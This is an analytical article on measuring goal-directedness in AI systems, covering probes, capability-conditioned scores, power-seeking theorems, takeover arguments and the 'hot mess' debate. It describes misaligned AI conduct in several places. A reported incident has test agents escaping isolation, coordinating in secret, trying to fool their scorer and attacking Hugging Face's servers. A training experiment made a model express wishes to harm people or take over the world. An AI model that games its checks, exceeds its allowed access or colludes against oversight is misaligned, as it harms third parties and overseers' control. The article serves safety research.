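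A predictor's apparent goal can also vary between runs. Suppose the prompt doesn't specify which mouse to imitate, so the predictor goes toward or away from the cheese at random on the first of ten trials and repeats that choice on the other nine. An observer of a single run would see ten consistent choices and calculate a MEG of 10 bits. Over many runs, MEG for the amount of cheese is 0. A utility function that rewards ten matching outcomes, whether the mouse gets the cheese every time or never, gives 9 bits, because only the first choice remains unpredictable. Restarting a run from the beginning would reveal that the goal was chosen at random, but restarting from the middle wouldn't, because the record would already show which mouse the predictor was imitating.

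Shanahan and colleagues consider the simulator itself to have no beliefs, goals or agency, "not even simulated versions". They add that the difference between playing an agent and being one starts to look moot when the system can send emails or otherwise act on the world. They also note that a chatbot playing twenty questions could commit itself to an object by writing it in a hidden note. The same method would work for a goal. Levine recounts that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, after another AI agent had supplied it. The victim of such an attack has little reason to care whether the goal belonged to the models or to characters they were playing.

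Reinforcement learning weakens the case that a language model is a simulator without goals. It rewards a model for the consequences of its own actions, and *Simulators* accepts that it tends to produce agents. Levine notes that developers now use it to improve language models at mathematics and coding, so the argument about incentives applies only to the first stage of their training. But Levine also points out that systems trained for reward often pursue something else, especially in an environment that differs from the training one.

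Suppose a developer trains the two-mice predictor by rewarding it for getting cheese, whatever the prompt. Its MEG for cheese alone rises from 0 to 1 bit. The new policy is consistent with either of two explanations, that training turned the predictor into a cheese-seeker or that training taught it to simulate one under every prompt.

Imitating a goal-directed agent and simulating one can lead to different behavior in other situations. If the cheese-seeking mice in the records also bit people, a predictor that had learned to simulate the seeker should bite more often, even though nobody rewarded biting. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) cite results of this kind to support their view that goals belong to a simulated character, the Assistant, which later training selects and refines. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and it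 then expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world. This didn't happen when the training prompts explicitly asked for the same insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain that writing insecure code unasked suggests malice, while writing it on request is little evidence of someone's character.

This is fairly strong evidence that characters influence how training generalizes, but it doesn't show that the Assistant is the only source of goals. Marks and colleagues leave open whether the underlying model might have its own aims and play the Assistant to achieve them, or whether it is more like an operating system that runs the character.

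An observer can use the measures under either view by reporting which prompts the score covers. The score describes one character if it covers one prompt, and what the characters have in common if it covers many.

### Preferences under different personas

If a model had goals of its own, apart from those of the characters it plays, some of its preferences should stay the same when the character changes. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for such preferences in two open-weight models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They repeatedly offered a model two tasks, recorded which one it chose to complete, and used these choices to fit a utility to each of several thousand tasks. They then trained a *probe*, a simple formula that estimates these utilities from the model's internal activity.

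The preferences changed with the character. When a prompt gave Gemma an evil persona, its utilities were almost unrelated to those of the default Assistant, with a correlation of −0.15. Pooling the two characters' choices would hide much of the structure in each, as it does with the two mice. A smaller change, the instruction "you adore cheese", raised both the model's preference for tasks about cheese and the probe's estimates for those tasks.

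However, the personas seem to partly share an internal signal for "this is the better task", even though they disagree about which tasks are better. The probe was trained only on the Assistant, but its estimates correlated at 0.24 with the evil persona's utilities. The correlation is weak, but the Assistant's own preferences would have predicted a negative one. Gilg and colleagues also used the probe to alter Gemma's internal activity, making one task look better and the other worse. On average over six personas, this moved the probability of choosing the favored task from about 0.05 to 0.95.

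Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign that the personas were all drawn toward the same preferences, as they might be if a single hidden agent were playing them all. Their method could have missed an agent whose aims didn't affect choices between ordinary tasks. Most of the personas also came from prompts, and steering choices in this way didn't work on Qwen, the larger model. A probe trained on the Assistant was almost useless for predicting the preferences of a version of Qwen that further training had made sadistic, and so was a probe trained on the sadistic version for predicting the Assistant's.

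## Trying versus being able: tests on language models

A mouse that doesn't get the cheese may have a poor sense of smell, or it may not care much about cheese. The outcome is the same, so measuring outcomes can't distinguish the two cases. Measuring how close the mouse's behavior comes to the best possible behavior usually can't either.

Suppose there is no ice and the cheese is equally likely to be on either side. A weak mouse smells the correct side on 60 percent of trials and always goes to the side it smells. A strong mouse can smell the correct side every time but goes there on only 75 percent of trials. Average optimization power is 0.6 bits for the weak mouse and 0.75 for the strong one. MEG, calculated from the cheese's position and the mice's steps, is 0.03 and 0.19 bits respectively. Both measures rank the strong mouse higher, even though only the weak one is doing its best.

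An observer who already knew about the weak mouse's nose could correct its MEG by treating the smell, rather than the cheese's position, as what the mouse observes. The weak mouse would then score the full 1 bit, because following the smell is always its better option. But observers rarely know a system's limits beforehand, and some limits, such as being bad at arithmetic, have no obvious place in a causal influence diagram.

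### Performance as a share of ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use one's resources and capabilities for a given goal. Their measure, *capability-conditioned goal-directedness*, compares how well a system does with how well its abilities would let it do:

GD = (E[R_π] − E[R_random]) / (max E[R_π′] − E[R_random])

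R is the system's performance, π is its actual policy, and the maximum is over all policies π′ that a system with its abilities could follow. The weak mouse scores (0.60 − 0.50) / (0.60 − 0.50) = 1. The strong mouse scores (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.5, even though it eats more often.

A system that does worse than random action gets a negative score. A score above 1 means the observer underestimated the system's abilities. A stone has no score because the numerator and denominator are both zero.

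### The block-tower experiments

It is hard to find out what a system could do if it tried. Everitt and colleagues split a task into parts, test a language model on each part alone, and simulate how well it would do on the whole task if it performed each part as well as it did alone. Their tasks use three, four or five simulated blocks, each 5 to 10 centimeters tall. A model can measure a block any number of times, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 percent of the block's height.

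| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest tower of two | Estimating a height |
| Cognitive effort | Given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers so that the lower one is as tall as possible | Listing the divisions, calculating their heights, picking the best |
| Plan and execute | Build those two towers despite random slips and distracting text | The same three, plus building two specified towers |
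| Combined | Do the same without knowing the heights | All five |

Suppose four blocks are 6, 8, 8.5 and 9 centimeters tall. The simulation for the first task adds an error to each height, drawn from the errors the model made when its only task was to estimate one height. If the estimates are 6, 8.7, 8.4 and 8.8, the simulated model stacks the second and fourth blocks and gets 17 centimeters, when 17.5 was possible. A tower of two random blocks would average 15.75. If the simulated towers average 17.25 and the model's real towers average 16.5, they beat the random average by 1.5 and 0.75 respectively, so the model scores 0.75/1.5 = 0.5.

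Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, running each combination of task and number of blocks 30 times. Most models fell short of a full score on some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfalls were too small to be sure they were real.

The models often took too few measurements. Every model measured each block fewer times when the estimate was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and started building anyway. With one reading per block, a 9-centimeter block looks shorter than an 8.5-centimeter block about 34 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent with nine readings per block.

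A longer conversation might also make a model worse at everything, whether or not it is trying. To check this, the researchers led the Gemini models through the parts one by one in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the whole task, so the length of the conversation doesn't fully explain the drop.

The scores also differ from task performance. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building specified towers when that was the only task, but they did no better than the other models at planning and building together, which lowered their scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high on the same task without solving it perfectly. The models ranked in roughly the same order across all four tasks, which suggests that the score measures a fairly stable property of a model.

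### Encouragement and discouragement

If a model isn't trying, encouragement might help. Everitt and colleagues tested this with one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and only on the information-gathering task. In some runs they told it to "really go for it", and in others they told it that its answer didn't matter. The first prompt improved its performance and the second reduced it, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model performed far below its estimated ability.

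Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, tried ten such prompts on five models. Telling a model that its task was meaningless made its answers shorter and, as judged by another language model, worse. Prompts meant to motivate, such as the promise of a $1,000 reward, had mixed effects. The results for the discouraging prompts are hard to interpret because one of them said there was "no point in trying hard", so a model that did less may just have been following instructions.

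If a model improves after being encouraged, it had some ability it wasn't using. A lack of improvement is harder to interpret, because the model may have been unable to do better or the prompt may not have worked.

### When the test of ability fails too

Suppose the strong mouse also holds back when an experimenter tests its nose, and finds the correct side only 75 percent of the time. The experimenter will conclude that 75 percent is the best it can do, and its score will rise from 0.5 to 1. The method therefore detects only differences in effort between tests. Everitt and colleagues assume that short tasks need less motivation than long ones. Their results support this for the models they tested, but a system that hid an ability in both tests would get the maximum score.

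The score also covers only the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short or finish promptly, and a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing one of those goals effectively.

All eight models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The researchers also left out reasoning models, which often made up the environment's replies. Newer studies have found similar failures without calculating this score. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) describes 900 runs by three models, in which a recurring fault was guessing at information the models could have looked up with an available tool.

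*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) identifies 515 model-task pairs in which the model succeeded on some runs and failed on others under the same conditions. It argues that lack of ability can't explain this variation, because a model that can solve a task should do so consistently. The weak mouse is a counterexample. It always does its best, but its ability gives it only some chance of success on each trial, so its results vary.

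### A language model in a gridworld

The same question arises when a model navigates a maze, and researchers can look inside the model for an answer. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, find its way to a goal square. At each step the model read the whole grid as text, reasoned about it and chose one of four moves. The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from open floors to mazes without loops.

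The share of optimal moves fell from 97 percent on the smallest grids to 79 percent on the largest, and from 100 percent on open floors to 67 percent in the mazes. These drops seem to reflect limited ability. Rotating or reflecting a grid did not change the share significantly, which suggests that the model wasn't relying on a habit such as usually moving right.

The model's behavior in the experiments with keys looks less like limited ability. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 percent of runs. Only about 3 percent of its moves were non-optimal, but 75 percent of those went toward the key. In a different grid, which had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67 percent of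 runs.

The model had already solved the harder version with the door, so it was able to ignore a detour. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If it were scored only on reaching the goal square, it would seem slightly lacking in goal-directedness, but the cause may be a second goal.

### Wrong moves and wrong maps

If a model's internal map puts the goal in the wrong place, the model can head straight for that place and still make a wrong move. To look for such mistakes, Arghal and colleagues trained a probe, here a small neural network, to read the contents of each square from the model's internal activity just before the model started reasoning. The probe identified about 70 percent of squares correctly. Even on the largest grids, its estimates of the model's and the goal's positions were off by less than two squares on average, but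 it often missed walls. The researchers then worked out which moves would have been optimal if the decoded map were correct.

| Wall density | Moves optimal on the real grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Wrong moves that were optimal on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (open floor) | 100% | 94.6% | none to explain |
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
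| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| 1 (maze) | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

Averaged over the five grid sizes, 57.9 percent of the wrong moves were optimal on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than from a lack of goal-directedness.

But the probe also makes mistakes, and some wrong moves will match a wrong map by chance. If the decoded map matched the model's internal map, moves that were right only on the decoded map should outnumber moves that were right only on the real grid. The published percentages imply the opposite for the smallest grids, where about 1.3 percent of all moves were right only on the decoded map and 8.6 percent only on the real grid. On the largest grids, the two were about equally common, at roughly 13 percent each. The decoded map therefore seems to be an imprecise copy of the model's internal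 map, and the 57.9 percent is only a rough guide to how many wrong moves came from errors in that internal map.

Another probe tested for plans. It predicted the model's next move correctly 42 percent of the time before the model reasoned and 66 percent afterward, compared with 25 percent for guessing. It predicted all of the first five moves correctly in 7 percent of cases, compared with 0.1 percent for guessing.

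A probe may find information that the model doesn't use to choose its move. Arghal and colleagues tested this by replacing some of the model's internal activity with its activity on a grid where the goal or the model's position was different. Replacing the activity in one layer never changed the move in 456 attempts, but replacing it in all layers at once always did.

### Looking for goal-directedness itself

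Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to detect goal-directedness directly. For small decision tasks, they compared picking a policy at random with picking a random reward function and finding a nearly optimal policy for it. A policy is goal-directed to the extent that the second method is more likely than the first to produce it. They trained a classifier on policies of both kinds. If it gives a probability of 0.8 that a policy came from a reward function, the policy scores 0.8/0.2 = 4. A stricter version tests whether the policy suits *sparse* reward functions, which reward only a few states.

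Researchers tested this on language models by training copies of Meta's LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems. Some copies learned from every token, and others from only one or ten random tokens, as a stand-in for sparse reward. Using the copies' internal activity, a classifier correctly ranked them by how sparse their training signal was, even when they had trained on a different set of problems. It also classified a model trained on preferences between answers as sparsely trained, with about 66 percent accuracy.

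The classifier may have detected how much each copy had learned rather than whether it had a goal. All the copies learned to predict text, but those that learned from one token at a time got less out of each example. Xu and Rivera worry that the classifier responds to features of the training process, and admit that they have no reliable examples to check it against. A related classifier failed one of their checks. In a simulated taxi game, they changed 70 to 80 actions in each policy so that the taxi got stuck in loops, and that classifier rated the damaged policies about as goal-directed as before.

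In Rajcic and Søgaard's experiment with small networks, classifiers that used a network's weights instead of its activity couldn't identify which of two tasks it had learned. They conclude that the same goal can take so many forms inside a network that most pairs of goals become indistinguishable. For example, the order of the units within a hidden layer is arbitrary, so a layer of ten units has about 3.6 million arrangements that compute the same function. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge, however, that the classifiers may be at fault.

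### Knowing without doing

Internal evidence would be most useful if it showed that a system knew what to do but didn't do it. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in GPT-OSS-20B in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*. They decoded the model's beliefs about its position, the key and the door, and used inverse reinforcement learning to infer from its moves how much it valued each state. The *belief-action gap* is the difference in value between the best move, given the decoded beliefs, and the move the model made.

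For example, suppose a mouse's decoded belief gives a 0.7 probability that the cheese is on the right, and cheese is worth 1. Turning right has an expected value of 0.7 and turning left 0.3, so a mouse that turns left has a gap of 0.4. Even turning right loses 0.3 on average compared with knowing where the cheese is, but that loss comes from uncertainty and isn't part of the gap.

The model's average gap was 0.47 when the researchers made it move without reasoning and 0.27 after it had reasoned. Its decoded beliefs became less certain after reasoning, so reasoning seems to have helped it use information more than acquire it. These numbers are unreliable, because the inferred values predicted only 29 percent of the model's moves in new states before reasoning and 45 percent afterward. In three clearer cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and moved that way anyway.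 *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls this the "knowing-doing gap" and gives the example of models that can predict an opponent's next move but fail to adapt to it.

Changing the model's written reasoning affected its moves much more than editing its internal activity did. When the researchers gave the model the beginning of its reasoning from a different decision, it favored the move from that decision with a probability of 0.60 to 0.67. Steering its internal activity toward a chosen move worked in 3.6 percent of cases, no more often than pushing it in a random direction.

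Such evidence can rule out ignorance as the reason for a failure, which behavior alone often can't. It doesn't show that the model wasn't trying, because the model may lack the ability to turn its knowledge into action. It also doesn't always identify the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that finds cheese by searching for something yellow. A perfect reading of its brain would show only a search for yellow things, and whether that amounts to a search for cheese depends on what else in the maze is yellow.

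## Whether danger comes from goal-directedness, optimization power or both

Much of the interest in measuring goal-directedness and optimization power comes from a worry that a capable AI might take power from people and resist attempts to stop it. Some researchers hold that only an AI that pursues goals would do this, some that the ability to reach difficult outcomes is enough, and some that it takes a combination. The answer affects both testing and design. Developers can try to build AI without goals if those are the source of the danger, but if the source is optimization power, they have to limit it, as quantilizers do.

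### Three arguments

Rohin Shah, who pointed out that every policy maximizes some utility function, concluded that people could build capable AI without goals. Richard Ngo argued in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020) that an AI would seek power over the world mainly if its goals were large in scope. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposed getting the benefits of advanced AI from many separate services with bounded tasks. In 2025 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI", which would explain observations and answer questions but have no goals to pursue in the world. The argument behind these proposals is roughly this:

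1. The danger is that an AI will gain power over people and keep it.
2. An AI will seek power only as a means to some goal that it pursues.
3. An AI can be very useful without pursuing goals of that kind.

It follows that the danger requires goal-directedness and that developers can avoid it.

Nate Soares of MIRI defends the opposite view, which he shares with Yudkowsky. Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, claimed that AI's weakness at long projects and its apparent lack of desires were more or less the same fact. He paraphrases an example of Yudkowsky's. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. The argument has four premises:

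1. The world is too full of surprises for a fixed plan to reach a difficult, distant target.
2. A system that reliably reaches such targets must keep returning to them whatever gets in its way.
3. Its targets probably won't be exactly the ones its designers intended.
4. People who try to correct the system or switch it off are one more obstacle.

A system with enough power to steer outcomes is therefore dangerous, regardless of its internal workings. Soares supports the third premise with the example of human evolution. Early humans seemed to be trying to maximize their number of descendants, but the invention of birth control showed that they had wanted other things, such as good meals and friends.

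Soares says that an AI "wants" an outcome in the behaviorist sense if the AI brings it about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. In the terms used here, this is robustness, an outcome-based property. Because he defines having a goal by results, any system with enough steering power has one, so he doesn't deny that dangerous systems have goals.

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) requires several properties together:

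1. An AI can take power only if it is better than the best people at tasks that bring power, such as hacking, persuasion or military strategy.
2. It will use these abilities to take power only if it makes and carries out plans toward objectives.
3. Its plans will include taking power only if it understands what power over people would let it do.

On this view, danger requires capability, planning and strategic awareness. Carlsmith uses this combination to pick out the systems most worth worrying about, but doesn't claim that all others are harmless.

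### A planner without aims

A program could find an effective plan for almost any outcome a user types in, and then stop. Its plans would score very high on optimization power, but the program would have no goal that persists between requests. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, raised a case like this in the discussion of Soares's essay. A system may be good at answering "Which action would maximize the expected amount of X?" without having X as a goal. To tell whether it does, one should check whether it keeps the same goal when the question is about Y.

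Another participant quoted Soares's earlier reply that full plans are too big to write in advance. A complete plan for a project with ten experiments, each with four possible results, would need over a million final branches, and would also have to specify how to rethink the subject after each surprise. The program would have to either recommend running an AI that reacts to events or give one step at a time.

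Critics answered that a user can ask again after each step. One critic imagined training an AI for six-month projects by having a person rate each hour of its work. Such an AI would probably learn to do what the rater approves of, which isn't the same as wanting the project to succeed. It might also be less effective, and the critic conceded that nobody knows by how much.

I think Soares is right that a program and its user together want a target in his sense, because they keep returning to it. But the combination doesn't have to treat people as obstacles, because the user can type in a different target or stop asking. Christiano pointed out that arguments about AI risk rely on people being unable to control what the AI wants. A defender of Soares agreed that an AI that wanted only what its prompt told it to want would be very safe, but expected further training to make AI systems' aims harder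 to see. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether people can still redirect a system once it is powerful.

The planner also weakens the claim that an AI seeks power only for goals of its own. Suppose 1,000 plans would achieve the requested outcome, and 900 of them involve taking control of something that belongs to other people. If the program picks at random among the successful plans, it will recommend one of those 900 plans 90% of the time. A user who follows the plan without understanding it will gain power that neither the user nor the program was seeking. Bengio and colleagues suggest using a Scientist AI to estimate the harm an action might do and block it if the risk is too high. That could catch many such plans, but the check would then be providing the safety rather than the planner's lack of goals.

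### Weak agents and narrow optimizers

A determined but weak agent has the opposite profile. The mouse on very bad ice, for example, gets a full MEG score but does barely better than chance. An AI like this would repeatedly try to take power and fail. A high behavioral score is therefore a poor warning unless the tester also measures what the system can bring about. This is consistent with Shah and Drexler, who say only that danger requires goals.

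A chess program has a lot of steering power over a narrow domain. Soares uses it as an example of wanting because it reaches checkmate whatever moves its opponent makes. It is also hard to redirect toward anything outside chess. Yet it does nothing to stop its opponent from unplugging it, because its power supply isn't part of the game. A system can treat people as obstacles only if its model of the world includes them and its actions can affect them. This supports Carlsmith's requirement of strategic awareness.

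However, a pandemic virus has neither plans nor awareness. It spreads through many populations, evolves around immunity and drugs, and nobody can give it a different target. So Carlsmith's conditions aren't necessary for every large-scale danger from something hard to stop. They are more plausible as conditions for a deliberate takeover. A self-copying program that evolved in the same way might be dangerous while lacking two of the three conditions, planning and awareness.

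### What the power-seeking theorems need

Some formal results show that most goals favor keeping one's options open. A 2021 version assumed that agents act optimally. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) showed in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that a weaker property is enough.

The simplest example comes from the video game Pac-Man. The player can die at once by running into a ghost, or survive and end up with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death is the best outcome in two of the six possible orders, so a maximizer dies in those two and survives in the other four.

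A decision process is *retargetable* from death to survival if rearranging its settings always turns a choice of death into a choice of survival. If each setting that favors death has n such rearrangements, and no two of these settings share a rearrangement, then at least n times as many settings favor survival as death. The table applies this definition to five ways of deciding whether Pac-Man lives or dies.

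| Decision process | Settings that favor survival | Retargetable toward survival |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the outcome with the highest utility | 4 of 6 | Yes |
| Picks one of the three outcomes at random | 6 of 6 | Yes, trivially |
| Dies if a dial from 1 to 6 is at 1, and otherwise survives | 5 of 6 | Yes |
| Always dies | 0 of 6 | No |
| Always takes the cherry | 6 of 6 | Yes, trivially |

The theorem therefore requires a property other than goal-directedness. Averaged over the six settings, the maximizer and the random chooser both survive two-thirds of the time, although the maximizer's MEG for its utilities is 1.58 bits and the random chooser's is 0.

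The theorem does require some ability to reach outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli compare their random chooser to someone who drives to a random destination, rather than someone who turns the steering wheel at random. Their example is the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge. Far more final screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, so most rewards for the final screen favor leaving. But an older learning method called DQN never finds its way out, and no choice of reward can make it leave. A method that can explore three more rooms is retargetable. If it produces a player that stays in the first room for a key, swapping the key's reward with that of a sword in another room makes the player leave to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive learning methods are generally more retargetable.

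In "Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power", retargetability is a property of the training process, and power-seeking is a property of the policy it produces. Flint's redirectability concerns small changes to a system that is already running. An AI can score high on one and low on the other. For example, developers might be able to train it toward many different goals but be unable to change its goal afterward. This combination seems the most worrying, because the paper's theorem about power-seeking applies to the training process and nobody can correct a mistake once training is over. A model that accepts a new goal with every prompt is easier to correct, at least while it keeps obeying prompts.

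The theorem counts settings but doesn't measure how likely developers are to choose each one, and developers don't choose rewards at random. It also doesn't show that an agent will resist losing its options. The random chooser might pick a fruit, but it has no reason to pick a fruit again if offered a second choice. Turner and Tadepalli add that a trained agent may not pursue its reward at all, and they consider it speculative that different rewards would instill different goals.

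### Whether capable models fail like a hot mess

All three arguments are about an AI that pursues the wrong target steadily. In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed instead that more intelligent systems behave less coherently, and called this the *hot mess* theory. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested it by splitting a model's errors into two parts:

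error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers vary between runs. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has an average squared error of 9, all from bias. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 half the time also has an average squared error of 9, but all from variance. *Error-incoherence* is the variance divided by the average squared error, so it is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

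Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models on multiple-choice science and general knowledge questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. They usually ran each question at least 30 times. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. Models usually reason longer on harder questions, but the pattern also appeared when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, which were about equally accurate.

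Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions. On the hardest ones, they were either about as coherent as smaller models or less so, though that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that steps toward the lowest point of a simple function. As these networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they learned the right target sooner than they learned to follow a long path to it. The researchers conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

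The post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026) objects that the ratio doesn't show how large the errors are. A model that almost never errs can have an error-incoherence near 1, while a broken model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0. The post also notes that in another model family, Gemma 3, larger models were more coherent than smaller ones on four of five groups of questions. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the results also fit an explanation unrelated to the models tested.

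One of the researchers replied that the link with longer tasks is extremely robust, and that developers try to reduce total error without caring how it divides into bias and variance. The researcher added that if a very capable model errs, it is better for its errors to be inconsistent, because an unwanted goal would then not stay the same across copies of the model or over time. The researchers conceded that "coherence" was a confusing name. They had measured whether errors agree between runs, but had not studied whether they agree within a single run.

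That concession matters for the argument about danger. Suppose a system pursues its assigned goal in nine runs out of ten and the opposite goal, just as steadily, in the tenth. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, its average result is 0.9, the squared bias is 0.01 and the variance is 0.09, so the error-incoherence is 0.9. A tester would call this system a hot mess, although it pursues a single goal throughout each run, and one run may be enough to do great harm.

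Incoherent systems aren't necessarily weak, either. In the discussion of the critical post, one commenter agreed that Google is less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, but it is also far more capable. The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for the much stronger agents of late 2026. Hägele and colleagues also warn that bias could dominate if developers train a model on the wrong objective, a problem they think was largely absent from their tasks.

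### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Each agent was supposed to solve a cybersecurity exercise in one specified way. The developers of the exercises estimate that 30 to 40 percent of them cannot be solved that way.

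Agents given impossible exercises tried to pass by other means. Within hours they could produce the correct answers without solving anything. But they believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had got the answers, so they held them back and spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI hadn't included that check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and passed.

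Nobody calculated any of the measures during the incident. The table gives the results one would expect from METR's account.

| Measure | Goal or target | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| MEG | Solving the exercise as instructed | Low |
| MEG | A passing grade from the scorer the agents imagined | High |
| Signed MEG | A passing grade from the real scorer | Low or negative |
| Improbability | A general way to fool the scorer | Zero, since they never found one |
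| Improbability | Access to Hugging Face's servers | Very high |
| Robustness | Continuing the shared effort | High for the group, lower for single agents |

The two scores for a passing grade differ because MEG doesn't account for false beliefs. If we count only the choice between submitting a known answer and continuing to look for a disguise, an agent that always continues has a signed MEG of 1 bit if the scorer checks its methods and −1 bit if it doesn't. An observer who knew how the scorer really worked might have concluded that the agents were avoiding a good grade.

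Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts, because the results would help the other agents. A utility function for the group's success predicts this behavior better than one for each agent's own grade. A tester who scored the agents one at a time would have missed this and might also have underestimated what they could do. METR judged that together they reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. Carlsmith's capability requirement therefore has to apply to groups as well as to single systems.

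The testers cared about whether the exercises were solved, and by that measure agents with impossible exercises achieved nothing. Gaining access to another company's servers was far more improbable, but no one running a benchmark would have listed it as a possible outcome. An improbability score could have measured how serious the attack was afterward, but would have been of little use as a warning.

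Measuring robustness would have been more informative, and OpenAI accidentally ran something like the experiment needed to do so. On July 6 it replaced the software that agents in earlier runs had been using to communicate, which erased their messages. By July 8 agents in new runs had set up another message board. When the agent that started it was running low on time, it passed its notes to an agent with a larger budget. Activity fell sharply only after many runs ended at once on July 12, for reasons METR couldn't determine.

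The agents also seem to have adapted as Kenton and colleagues' causal test requires. They began disguising their methods after a paper about the exercises led them to expect the extra check. An experimenter could test this properly by telling some agents that the scorer checks only the answer and seeing whether they submit it immediately.

This incident is evidence against the idea that an AI seeks power only when its goals are large in scope. The agents were pursuing a grade, and this led them to seek credentials, computing resources and access to other people's systems. The incident also fits Soares's prediction that a system good at getting around obstacles will get around the ones people have set up. But other kinds of obstacles still stopped some agents. For example, one agent proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to data, another vetoed this as social engineering, and the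 first obeyed. METR found no sign that any agent tried to alert a human.

The hot mess theory fits this case rather poorly. Over 90 percent of the 533 agents already active on the board joined the attack, so the failure was highly consistent between runs. But the agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them, and their coordination sometimes broke down. The exercise was also impossible, which makes it close to the badly specified objectives for which Hägele and colleagues expected bias to dominate. METR had to rely on AI agents to read most of the records and warns that these readers made mistakes, so its figures for the attackers' motives are less certain than the fact that they attacked.

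### Risks that need neither property

Misuse requires neither a goal-directed AI nor one that steers outcomes. Someone who wants to make a weapon supplies the goal and does the steering, so the AI only has to provide a missing piece of knowledge. A lookup table containing the right answer would be just as dangerous. To estimate this risk, a tester has to find out what a model knows and who can get it to answer.

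Ordinary mistakes can also cause harm when a system's scores for goal-directedness and optimization are not unusual. Levine gives the example of a drone that delivers a pizza to the middle of a highway because its map is wrong. The drone has a harmless goal and modest abilities, and making it less goal-directed would not correct the map.

Levine also describes *gradual disempowerment*, in which people lose control without any single AI taking it. Competition pushes companies and governments to hand decisions to systems they don't understand, because those that refuse fall behind. For example, a trading program might outperform human traders for reasons its makers can't explain. Institutions now serve human interests partly because they consist of people, and this may change as AI agents replace those people. Each agent could have a narrow task, limited power and a low score on every measure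 described here.
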